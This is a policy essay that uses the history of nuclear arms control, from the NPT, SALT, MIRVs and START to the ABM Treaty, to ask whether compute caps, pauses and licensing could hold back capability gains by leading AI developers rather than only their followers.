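# Can governance limit frontier capability gains among leading AI developers?

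## Limiting spread and limiting improvement

Arms control restrains weapons by agreement, usually between governments that expect to remain rivals. Since the Second World War it has dealt mainly with nuclear weapons. Few new states have acquired them, but the states that already had them have kept improving them. Nuclear specialists call the spread to new states horizontal proliferation, and the growth or improvement of existing arsenals vertical proliferation. People who want governments to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) now propose similar measures, including caps on the computing power that goes into a system, pauses in development, and licences for the largest projects. The question is whether these measures would hold back the companies that already lead the field or mostly the ones trying to catch up.

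Horizontal proliferation is the spread of a weapon to actors that did not have it, while vertical proliferation is growth in what existing holders have. Some sources define vertical proliferation slightly more narrowly. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, reserves the term for better weapons in existing stockpiles. Richard Haass's 2024 Project Syndicate article, *The Other Proliferation*, uses it in much the same way for the efforts of China, Russia and the United States to upgrade their arsenals. A wider sense that includes both numbers and quality is more useful, because the two can move in opposite directions.

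### The unequal terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The main legal barrier to horizontal proliferation is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which states began signing in 1968 and which took effect in 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* lists the five states that qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

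Article I forbids the five to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or to help or encourage a non-holder to make its own. Article II forbids non-holders to receive, make or otherwise acquire the weapons, or to seek help in making them. Article III requires each non-holder to accept safeguards, including inspections, from the International Atomic Energy Agency on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, under an agreement that must take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. It also bars every member from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-holder unless safeguards cover the material.

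None of the three articles covers what a holder does with its own arsenal. A holder could double its warheads or make its missiles twice as accurate and still comply with all three.

Article VI is the only article that addresses the holders' arsenals, and its wording is loose. Every party, holder or not, undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" and on disarmament, but the article sets no numerical limits, deadlines or inspections. Lawyers and historians disagree about how much it demands. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the judges of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held unanimously that states must both pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the drafters committed states to pursue measures and deliberately did not require them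 to conclude any. In this account, which draws on the work of Matthew Harries, the article was meant to soften the "second-class" status that non-holders were accepting, and enough of them accepted it because they valued a world with fewer nuclear states more than they valued disarmament. Even under the court's more demanding reading, a holder can test a better missile without breaching any specific term.

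The non-holders also cannot make the treaty's terms stricter by themselves, because an amendment needs a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, which made the non-holders' promise permanent without making the holders' promise any less vague.

Later events fit the treaty's text fairly well. Cameron recounts that in the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought West Germany and as many as seven other countries might soon build nuclear weapons. Of those eight, only China, India and Israel have them today (South Africa built a few and gave them up). Nine states now hold nuclear weapons, and the treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The treaty was not the only cause, since American promises to defend allies also gave several capable states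 a reason not to build weapons. On the vertical side, SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that all nine holders were modernising their arsenals in 2025. Weapons have improved even though the world total has fallen in most years since the Cold War, to an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The total fell because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than they deployed new ones, and SIPRI expects the decline to end soon.

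The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed, for the third time in a row, to agree on a closing document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major reason was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Much of the trouble at a conference that was supposed to address the arms race therefore came from a dispute over a state that has no nuclear weapons.

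### Limits on numbers and limits on quality

A quantitative limit restricts how many weapons or systems a party may hold, while a qualitative limit restricts what they can do or the work that would improve them. Burns, in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, makes the same distinction between the numbers of weapons and their design. The two kinds of limit are easy to confuse in an actual treaty because negotiators tend to write both as numbers.

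Two clauses from the US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) show the problem. In the 1972 Interim Agreement, whose text FAS reproduces, the two sides agreed not to start building additional fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July of that year. The United States then had 1,054 such launchers and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618 in service or under construction, according to an analysis from the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The agreement limited the number of silos rather than the power of the missiles in them. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a summary of the agreement, explains that both sides could modernise their launchers within set dimensions. They could also put several warheads on a missile that had carried one. Giving each of a thousand launchers three warheads instead of one raises the number of targets they can threaten from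 one thousand to three thousand. An encyclopedia entry, *SALT Treaties*, says that the number of warheads kept growing significantly, which seriously undercut the limits on launchers.

The two governments signed SALT II in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it. Its fourth article, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, forbade either side to test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more reentry vehicles (the casings that carry warheads to their targets) than that type had carried in tests by 1 May 1979. This limit is a number, but it works as a limit on quality because it restricts what one missile can do. In the treaty's opening article, which NTI reprints, the two governments promised to limit both the number and the quality of their strategic offensive arms.

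Gessert and Cover (1976), in *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, a study for the US arms control agency, went further and doubted that a purely qualitative limit could exist. They pointed out that a ban on some improvement sets its permitted quantity at zero. The two kinds of limit differ in what the number applies to. A ceiling on how many AI chips a company may own is a limit on quantity, while a ceiling on the number of operations that may go into training any one model is an attempt to limit quality, using the operation count as a proxy for capability.

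Gessert and Cover also asked at what stage of a weapon's life a limit could work. They ranked research and military budgets as the least feasible things to control. Outsiders can hardly verify research before it leads to a particular weapon, and a smaller budget doesn't show a rival which weapons were cut back. For a major breakthrough, they judged early testing to be the first workable stage, since a long-range missile needs a test range large enough for the other side to observe from a distance. AI companies test inside their own data centres, so outsiders may not be able to observe those tests in the same way.

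### How AI models improve

Whether a limit reaches quality in AI depends on where better models come from. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer combines to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer or a program. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers have the model predict the next fragment ("token") in an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters each time so that its predictions become less wrong. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. For the usual kind of model a common approximation is

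C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters in use and D the number of tokens. A trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens come to about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Larger models that train on more data generally predict better, and they tend to do better at other tasks as well, so spending more compute is the most direct way to a stronger model.

Better methods can also improve capability. Cleaner data or a more efficient design can give the same capability for less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If better methods mean a job now takes a quarter of the compute it took then, a run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 4 × 10²⁶. A cap on the raw number of operations does not limit this gain in efficiency.

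After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often ones with checkable answers such as mathematics or programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This stage also uses compute, much of it to generate the attempts, and it can improve abilities that pretraining left weak. Models also use compute while answering. The same model, with its parameters unchanged, often does better if it can reason for longer, try several solutions and compare them, or work alongside many copies of itself. A limit on training does not directly restrict this computation, because it happens after training has ended.

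AI systems also help with the research by writing code, running experiments and suggesting new methods, which speeds up progress along all the other routes. If the improved models then help to build still better ones, the process becomes recursive self-improvement. This process uses research compute, which is the computing power a developer spends on experiments and other work towards future models, excluding final training runs.

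Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In December 2026 they are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind). Their leading public models are from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Chinese companies make the strongest models whose weights anyone can download, and those models trail the leaders by some months.

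### What counts as a limit that worked

People judge arms control by different standards because they want different things from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) separates three goals: disarmament, stability (fewer weapons that reward striking first) and advantage over a dangerous rival. An agreement can do well by one standard and badly by another. Cameron relates that the theorist Thomas Schelling admired the 1972 SALT agreements for making a disarming first strike very hard, but by 1985 was complaining that later talks had counted weapons while ignoring technical qualities such as accuracy and speed of delivery.

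The question about frontier AI developers needs a narrower standard, one that concerns capability alone. A limit worked if a capability that the parties could and would have built was absent or late because of it, and if equivalent gains did not arrive by substitution, that is, by a route the limit did not cover. In symbols,

delay = A − W,

where W is the date on which the parties would have had the capability without the limit, and A is the date on which they actually had it or its equal, by whatever route. The limit worked to the extent that A falls after W. Substitution pulls A back towards W. Gelber (1974), in *Technical Innovation and Arms Control*, observed that each superpower had to hedge against the chance that the other would "design around" an agreement, and a successful design-around is exactly the case in which A and W coincide even though everyone has complied.

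W is a guess, since nobody observes the world without the limit. But it can be based on evidence such as funding already approved, prototypes, what states outside the agreement built, and what the parties built as soon as the agreement lapsed.

A ban on a weapon nobody wants causes no delay, even if compliance is perfect, because there is no date W to push back. Gessert and Cover mention agreements on "non-controversial items", which governments can reach quickly to show good will. Such a ban can matter later if somebody comes to want the weapon, but it should be judged when that demand appears. The Hague Conference of 1899 prohibited dropping projectiles from balloons, when balloons were poor bombers, and the prohibition ran for only five years. By the First World War, the major powers had aircraft suited to bombing, and they used them.

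A limit that delays a weapon by ten years is harder to score. By this test it worked, even if the weapon eventually came, because it prevented the weapon's dangers for those ten years. How well it worked depends on what the parties built in the meantime. The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 had mixed results. According to Burns, more than 200 warships were under construction in 1921, so countries clearly wanted to build, and the treaties held back battleships for years. Meanwhile, admirals hurried to build cruisers just under the 10,000-ton line that defined the largest class. Cruisers can do some but not all of a battleship's work, so building them cancelled only part of the treaties' gain.

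The significance of a delay in AI depends on the pace of the field. Ten years was about one generation of weapons in the 1970s, while leading AI companies replace their best models within months. A limit can also leave an overhang, a stock of unused chips, methods or models that allows a rapid jump in capability once the limit ends. The time gained before the jump is real, but it is not a permanent reduction in capability. The delay also has to be worked out separately for leaders and followers, because a rule that delays a newcomer by five years but doesn't delay an incumbent limits spread without limiting improvement.

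### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

States own their nuclear weapons, whereas the frontier AI developers are private companies. All three are American-owned (though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London), so one government could bind them by ordinary law, without a treaty. That law would not cover competitors abroad, and the companies will probably say so.

The NPT can also separate the weapon from the civil technology. Article IV protects every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and safeguards are meant to detect material diverted from civil use to weapons. AI has no comparable dividing line, because the ability to write software or do research autonomously is both what customers pay for and what many proposals would restrain. Developers that limit this ability would therefore lose revenue that helps fund their next models, a loss states don't face when they forgo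 better warheads.

A state that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 remains a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty however old its missiles become, but an AI company that stopped improving its models would drop out of the frontier group, possibly within a year. Limiting improvement therefore also threatens an incumbent's position.

The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI models is that models can be copied. Each bomb needs its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is scarce, slow to make, and measurable by inspectors. A trained model is a file, so a thief, or a company that chooses to publish it, can pass on the whole capability almost for free. Methods also spread through papers and through staff who change jobs. Advances by the leading developers therefore spread much faster than advances in missiles did, which makes it hard to restrain followers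 for long while leaders advance freely. The nuclear precedent fits advanced chips better than it fits models, because chips are physical objects that come from a small number of factories and can be counted.

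## Why nuclear agreements left existing arsenals free to improve

The Interim Agreement that President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It let both sides modernise their missiles, and by the time it expired, both could hit far more targets from roughly the same number of launchers. Its limit on silo size was also loose. An accompanying statement ruled out significant growth, but the negotiators took that to permit 10 to 15 per cent, and a silo 15 per cent wider and deeper has about 50 per cent more volume (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). The agreement also banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones. The Americans wanted to define "heavy", but the Soviet delegation would not agree to a definition. The Soviet Union later filled many of its light-missile silos with the SS-19, which was much larger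 than the missile it replaced and carried six warheads.

### One launcher, several warheads

The multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, did more than any other technology to undermine the freeze. A MIRVed missile's main stages burn out and fall away a few minutes after launch, leaving a small manoeuvring stage, called the bus, that carries the warheads. The bus points itself, releases one warhead on a course to its target, fires its thrusters to change speed or direction slightly, and releases the next. Because the warheads then coast for thousands of kilometres, a small difference at release can make them land hundreds of kilometres apart. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history based on American archives, explains that MIRVs appealed to the military because it could double or triple its warheads without building new silos,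 and could send more of them than a missile defence could stop.

A count of launchers does not capture improvements to the missiles they hold. The two governments checked the agreement with their own satellites and radars, and a silo looks the same from above whether its missile has one warhead or three.

At the start of 1970 the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers, with one warhead on each missile. Ten years later it still had 1,054, but 550 of them held the three-warhead Minuteman III and the other 504 held single-warhead missiles, for a total of 2,154 warheads. The Soviet Union had roughly 1,300 ICBM launchers in 1970, nearly all for single-warhead missiles. In 1980 it had about 1,400, whose missiles carried more than 4,000 warheads. Rough estimates that include submarines and bombers put the American total at 4,000 to 5,000 warheads in 1970 and about 10,000 in 1980, and the Soviet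 total at around 2,000 in 1970 and at least 6,000 in 1980.

More warheads per missile also meant that an attacker could expect to destroy more of its rival's silos. Suppose two rivals have 100 silos each, a treaty bars both from building more, and each warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker can send only one at each silo, which has a 30 per cent chance of surviving. If every missile has three, the attacker can send two at each silo, and the chance of surviving both falls to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent.

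| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on each side before the attack | 100 | 100 |
| Warheads on each side before the attack | 100 | 300 |
| Warheads the attacker uses | 100 | 200 |
| Silos the attacker destroys | 70 | 91 |
| Warheads left to the victim | 30 | 27 |
| Warheads left to the attacker | 0 | 100 |

The attacker ends up disarmed against a rival with 30 missiles in the first case, and ahead by almost four to one in the second. The treaty count is the same in both, but only in the second does each government have reason to fear a surprise attack and to consider launching one.

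### Why nobody banned MIRVs

The MIRV predated the 1972 agreement. President Lyndon Johnson approved the American programme in January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet missile defences, and the first flight test was in August 1968. But the talks that led to the agreement were an opportunity to stop the MIRV, and people inside the US government recognised this at the time.

Their best argument was that a ban on flight tests had to come before either side finished testing. Satellites or radar can detect a test by following the missile and the objects it releases. But once a country has tested enough to trust the design, only an inspector at the silo can tell which missiles have several warheads, and the Soviet Union refused such inspections. According to Kieninger, the United States had flown seven tests of MIRVed Minuteman missiles by June 1969 and planned 21 more in the following year.

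In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose an immediate moratorium on tests of multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was about to lead the American delegation to the arms talks, went further. His plan, called "Stop Where We Are", would have frozen launchers and banned both MIRVs and missile defences. Smith warned the National Security Council that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency also noted that the Soviet Union had much larger missiles and would in time gain more from MIRVs than the United States. If 400 Soviet SS-9s carried eight warheads each, they could deliver 3,200 warheads against American silos.

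For a few weeks in 1969, a MIRV ban had support within the Nixon administration. Some of the staff of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, came to favour it, and in June the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, agreed that it was in the American interest, though he had changed his mind by September. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon sided with them, and when exploratory talks opened in Helsinki that November, he did not allow his delegation to raise MIRVs. The Soviet delegation did not raise them either.

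Under pressure from Congress, the White House proposed in April 1970 to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, and demanded on-site inspections. The Soviet counter-proposal banned production and deployment, but not testing, and included no inspections. The American proposal would have let the United States, which had nearly finished its tests, keep building MIRVs for storage, while the Soviet proposal would have let the Soviet Union, which had not started testing, catch up. Kieninger shows that the White House added the inspections so that Moscow would refuse. The United States successfully completed its tests that summer, after which a ban on tests alone would have kept the Soviet Union from acquiring a technology the Americans already had.

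Kissinger later gave a more sympathetic account in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a 1983 essay in Time. He wrote that the administration did not want to give up the one funded programme that could answer the Soviet missile build-up, doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos, and got no response when it hinted at a MIRV ban. The last claim fits poorly with the orders that kept Smith's delegation silent. Still, nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a sincere offer, as Kieninger concedes about Smith's plan.

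Kissinger soon regretted that MIRVs had not been limited. In March 1973 he told the new head of the American delegation that without limits on Soviet MIRVs the United States would face "an unbelievable strategic problem". In May he asked Brezhnev not to test MIRVs on land-based missiles, while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev refused, and Soviet MIRV tests began that summer. Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it. In December 1974 he told reporters that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world of MIRVs would mean, and his 1983 essay concluded that MIRVs had "doomed the SALT approach".

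The agreements Nixon signed in 1972 delayed MIRVs little, if at all. The United States was already fielding them by then, and the Soviet Union began to do so in 1974, about as soon as its engineers were ready.

### Partial rules on quality: SALT II and START II

Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford first tried to count MIRVs at Vladivostok in November 1974. They agreed that each side could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. Because neither side could look inside the other's silos, they decided that once a missile type had flown with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as MIRVed. This tied the count to something visible, but the ceiling was high. Even in 1979, the United States had only 1,046 MIRVed missiles. Soon after the summit, Firmage and Henry calculated in *Vladivostok and Beyond* that the Soviet Union could go from 1,410 warheads in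 its silos to 6,700 or more without breaking the deal, which did not limit the size, accuracy or number of warheads on each MIRVed missile.

SALT II, signed in 1979, filled some of these gaps. It froze existing ICBM types at the number of warheads they had already carried in tests, and allowed no more than ten warheads on a new ICBM and fourteen on a new submarine missile. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as new if it differed from an existing type by more than 5 per cent in features such as length, diameter, launch weight or payload, or if it had a different number of stages or type of fuel. During a test, a missile radios measurements, called telemetry, back to its engineers. The other side could intercept these signals and learn from them, so the treaty forbade encrypting them wherever that would impede verification.

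Although SALT II never took legal effect, both governments said they would keep to its terms, and for several years they mostly did. The Soviet Union used its allowance of one new missile type on the ten-warhead SS-24, then tested another missile, the SS-25. Soviet officials called the SS-25 a permitted modernisation of the old SS-13, while the Reagan administration called it a second new type. The two sides also argued over how much encryption was allowed. The ceiling on warheads per missile seems to have held better. American analysts believed that the SS-18 could lift twenty or more warheads, but the Soviet Union deployed it with no more than ten. It is uncertain whether it would have added more without a treaty. The United States could watch flight tests for a breach, though, because nobody would have trusted a missile to carry twenty warheads without testing it with that many. President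 Ronald Reagan abandoned the commitment to SALT II's terms in 1986.

The boldest rule of this kind was in START II, signed in January 1993, which banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The US and Russian legislatures both approved the treaty, but Russia's made its consent depend on a later protocol and on changes to the treaty limiting missile defences, and the US Senate never ratified these. According to the Arms Control Association, the American withdrawal from the missile-defence treaty in 2002 effectively ended START II. Russia fielded a new multiple-warhead missile, the Yars, in 2010. The United States had reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each by 2014, but for its own reasons.

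### Better warheads under lower ceilings

Later treaties sharply cut the number of deployed warheads. According to Gottemoeller's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I, signed in 1991) brought each side from about 12,000 deployed warheads to 6,000, a 2002 treaty brought them to about 2,200, and New START, which Gottemoeller negotiated for the United States, set the limit at 1,550. But over the same decades, each American warhead became much better at destroying hard targets such as silos.

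Most of the improvement came from accuracy. Engineers measure it by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target inside which half the warheads land. If R is the distance at which an explosion can still destroy the silo, the chance that one working warhead succeeds is approximately

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

A warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target when its lethal radius (R) equals its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half of such warheads would land. Halving the CEP raises the chance to about 94 per cent. Achieving the same gain with a bigger bomb would require eight times the explosive power, because R grows only with the cube root of explosive power. Limits on the number or explosive power of warheads therefore do not prevent an arms race in accuracy.

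*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) estimates how much better American warheads became at destroying hardened missile silos. A land-based missile warhead had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and above a 74 per cent chance in 2017. For submarine warheads, the chance rose from 9 per cent to 80 per cent for the more powerful of the two main types in 2017. If two submarine warheads are aimed at each of 200 silos and fail independently, about 166 silos survive the 1985 attack and 8 survive the 2017 attack. The inputs are public estimates of secret quantities, but reasonable errors in them would not eliminate so large a change.

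A new fuze contributed to the gain at sea. Ordinary fuzes detonate a warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead on course to overshoot explodes too far beyond the silo. *How US Nuclear Force Modernization Is Undermining Strategic Stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) describes a fuze that measures the warhead's height late in its fall and adjusts the moment of explosion, so that a warhead about to overshoot explodes earlier, above the target and close enough to destroy it. The paper estimates that the fuze roughly tripled the killing power of the American missile force. The fuze entered service from 2009 as part of a programme to extend the life of an existing warhead. It did not change any total counted under a treaty, and officials could truthfully describe the work as maintenance.

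Article V of New START, in force from 2011, permits modernisation and replacement in almost the same words as the 1972 agreement. The treaty also counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. In December 2020 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had modernised more than 85 per cent of its strategic nuclear forces. Trachtenberg (2021), a former Pentagon official, cites this figure in *Overselling and Underperforming* as evidence that the treaties restrained only one side, and complains that the United States meanwhile put off replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers. The United States did delay replacing them, but the accuracy and fuze figures show that what they carried still improved.

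### Since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no legally binding limit has applied to American or Russian nuclear forces since then (Woolf 2026, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*). Putin had offered to observe the old ceilings for another year if Washington did too. The United States declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August.

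Talks have not produced a replacement. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control negotiations, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026). On 5 December the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, doubted that reviving the earlier agreements would be useful, as reported in *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (Kommersant, 2026).

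For now, each arsenal is limited only by what its owner chooses to build and can afford. The number of deployed warheads could rise quickly, because New START limited those but let both sides keep others in storage. In July a Russian diplomat, Gennady Gatilov, alleged that Washington had confirmed it was ready to draw on this reserve and to convert some aircraft back to nuclear use. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a Russian state media report, includes the claim but no American reply. The treaty's ceiling did leave the United States with unused capacity, since many of its missiles that now carry one warhead were built for three.

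### Why the treaties left quality alone

The simplest explanation is that governments wanted to improve their arsenals. Kissinger told senators in 1972 that the Interim Agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. Nixon had told his military chiefs the year before that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves". The Soviet Union, which was behind, had its own reason to refuse limits. In 1964 it rejected an American proposal for a freeze that would have locked in its inferiority, and in 1973 Brezhnev turned down Kissinger's MIRV proposal, which would have had a similar effect. A freeze on quality preserves the existing ranking, so it appeals least to a laggard that expects to catch up, and a leader that expects to pull further ahead has little reason to offer one. Frontier AI developers and their nearest rivals are in much the same position.

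Visibility also affected what the agreements limited. Gottemoeller explains that negotiators concentrated on missiles and launchers because satellites can see them and count them as they are destroyed. Warheads go into storage, where neither country has wanted foreign inspectors. A better guidance system or fuze is even harder to detect because it does not change how the missile looks. This explains the lack of limits on accuracy well, but not the lack of a MIRV ban. Kissinger's science advisers thought the United States could monitor such a ban without inspectors, and the White House still did not want one.

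Domestic politics then made modernisation a condition of agreement. Trachtenberg points out that the Nixon and Carter administrations presented the two SALT agreements as good for American security only if key weapons programmes went ahead, and that the Senate approved New START on assurances that the Obama administration would rebuild all three parts of the nuclear force. In 1972, MIRVs helped justify an agreement that allowed the Soviet Union more launchers. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, reassured Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the permitted American missiles added up to about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. MIRVs, which the agreement did not limit, were thus one of the main arguments for accepting it. William Van Cleave, who had served on the American delegation, called it an "apparent inconsistency" to promise that a treaty would achieve its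 goals provided the country also built the weapons the treaty did not restrict.

Defenders of the treaties argue that limits on numbers were worth having even though the weapons kept improving. A military planner who knows how many launchers a rival is allowed, and can check, does not need to build for the worst case. Gottemoeller argues that only arms control can make deployments stable and predictable and keep an arms race from bankrupting the country, and that the early failure to contain MIRVs pushed both sides towards real reductions in the 1980s. Under New START, inspectors visited missile bases and counted the warheads on individual missiles, which would have been unthinkable in 1972. Woolf also credits the 1970s agreements with easing the pressure to build, although they did not limit the number of warheads.

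Trachtenberg replies that the promised stability never arrived, and notes that the Soviet Union went from about 2,500 strategic weapons in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. That is a strong point against the SALT ceilings as limits on warheads, but a weaker one against START I and its successors, under which the numbers fell steeply and both sides could confirm it. Defenders also argue that the agreements made arsenals more predictable, which could be true even if they didn't slow any improvements in capability. But those improvements also reduced predictability, since each gain in accuracy changed what 1,550 warheads could do, and a planner who knew only the number could predict less from it.

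## Nuclear-era limits on quality: missile defences, test bans and missile classes

Washington and Moscow limited weapons quality in several areas, though not in accuracy or multiple warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. A series of treaties between 1963 and 1996 restricted nuclear test explosions, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missile.

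### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

A missile defence uses radars to track incoming warheads and interceptor missiles to destroy them. In the 1960s, American officials recognised a reason to limit even these defensive systems. If a treaty caps offensive missiles while defences keep improving, one side may eventually be able to strike first and shoot down any missiles the other side fires back. Gottemoeller recounts that this argument baffled the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when President Johnson put it to him in 1967. By 1972 the Soviet leadership had accepted it.

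The treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Article V limited quality. Its main commitment, quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, was "not to develop, test, or deploy" any system or component based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. That left only fixed defences on land, which satellites can count and which protect a limited area. Article V also banned launchers that fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, and an agreed statement banned interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. Nixon and Brezhnev left much the same device unrestricted on offensive missiles.

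The word "develop" needed a boundary because outsiders cannot tell what a physicist is working on. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban applied once a prototype or rough working model left the laboratory for field testing. Scientists could design a space-based laser and test its parts indoors, but they could not put it in orbit and fire it at a missile. Smith gave verification as one reason for drawing the line there.

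The treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. A country can build interceptors fairly quickly, but a radar able to guide them over a wide area takes years, so a new one anywhere else would be an early sign of a forbidden defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet land. Moscow said for years that it was for tracking objects in space. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it before it ever operated.

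A more damaging dispute concerned the treaty's wording. In 1983 President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme whose boldest designs put lasers and interceptors in orbit. In October 1985 his administration announced a "broad" interpretation of the treaty, under which it could develop and test such weapons. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, based this on Agreed Statement D, which, as NTI explains, dealt with future ABM systems. The statement called for talks on limiting any that used new physical principles. Sofaer argued that it would be pointless if Article V already banned those systems, so Article V must cover only the interceptors, launchers and radars of 1972.

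Defenders of the narrow reading replied that the treaty defined an ABM system by its purpose and listed those three parts as what it "currently" consisted of, which implied that later technology would count too. They argued that Agreed Statement D still had a function, because it governed lasers at fixed sites on land, where Article V did not apply. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the negotiating and ratification records in 1987 and supported the narrow reading. Congress then refused to fund tests that went beyond it, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. A rule about technology has to describe inventions that don't exist yet, which leaves room for such disputes. Congress settled this one, and the Soviet Union could do little except protest.

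### Restraint, or technology that did not work?

The two governments may have given up very little. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* says the American missile defence system of the time "wouldn't work", cost a great deal and faced a Senate unwilling to fund it. Cameron notes that in August 1969 its funding had passed the Senate by a margin of one. The United States completed the one site it was still allowed, in North Dakota, but in October 1975 the House of Representatives voted to shut it down the day after it became fully operational, which suggests that the limit was hardly constraining the United States.

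But a ban on field tests also keeps a technology immature, because engineers learn from tests. The poor state of missile defence in 1985 or 2000 therefore doesn't prove that the treaty made no difference. The Soviet Union made a limit on defences its main demand, so it clearly thought American engineers might succeed. By 2001 the treaty was interfering with actual work. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, postponed tests in which a ship's radar would have tracked long-range missiles, on the grounds that they might violate the treaty. Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* identifies Article V as the provision that George W. Bush's administration found restrictive. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

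America's record since then is the best available evidence of what it would have built without the treaty. It installed the first interceptors in silos in Alaska in 2004. By the end of 2017 it had 44 in Alaska and California, fewer than half the 100 that the treaty had allowed at a single site, though the treaty had banned using any to defend the whole country, as these were meant to do. They have hit their targets in just over half of their tests. A ship first shot down a target of intercontinental range in November 2020, eighteen years after the ban on sea-based systems lapsed. Nobody had fielded interceptors in space by January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered plans for them.

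Progress was this slow even with complete freedom to test and billions of dollars a year, so the treaty probably delayed sea- and space-based defences by some years, but by much less than the thirty years it was in force. It also left a way to develop them, because it did not cover defences against shorter-range missiles. The interceptor that succeeded in 2020 came from a programme that the US Navy had begun in the 1990s to stop those missiles. The treaty probably had a larger effect on older technology. Both sides knew how to build nuclear-tipped interceptors on land, and the Soviet Union already had some around Moscow, but neither built the hundreds more that a nationwide defence would have needed.

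### What a nuclear test is for

A test ban prohibits one step in developing a weapon without limiting the weapon itself. How much this hinders designers depends on whether they can develop the weapon without testing.

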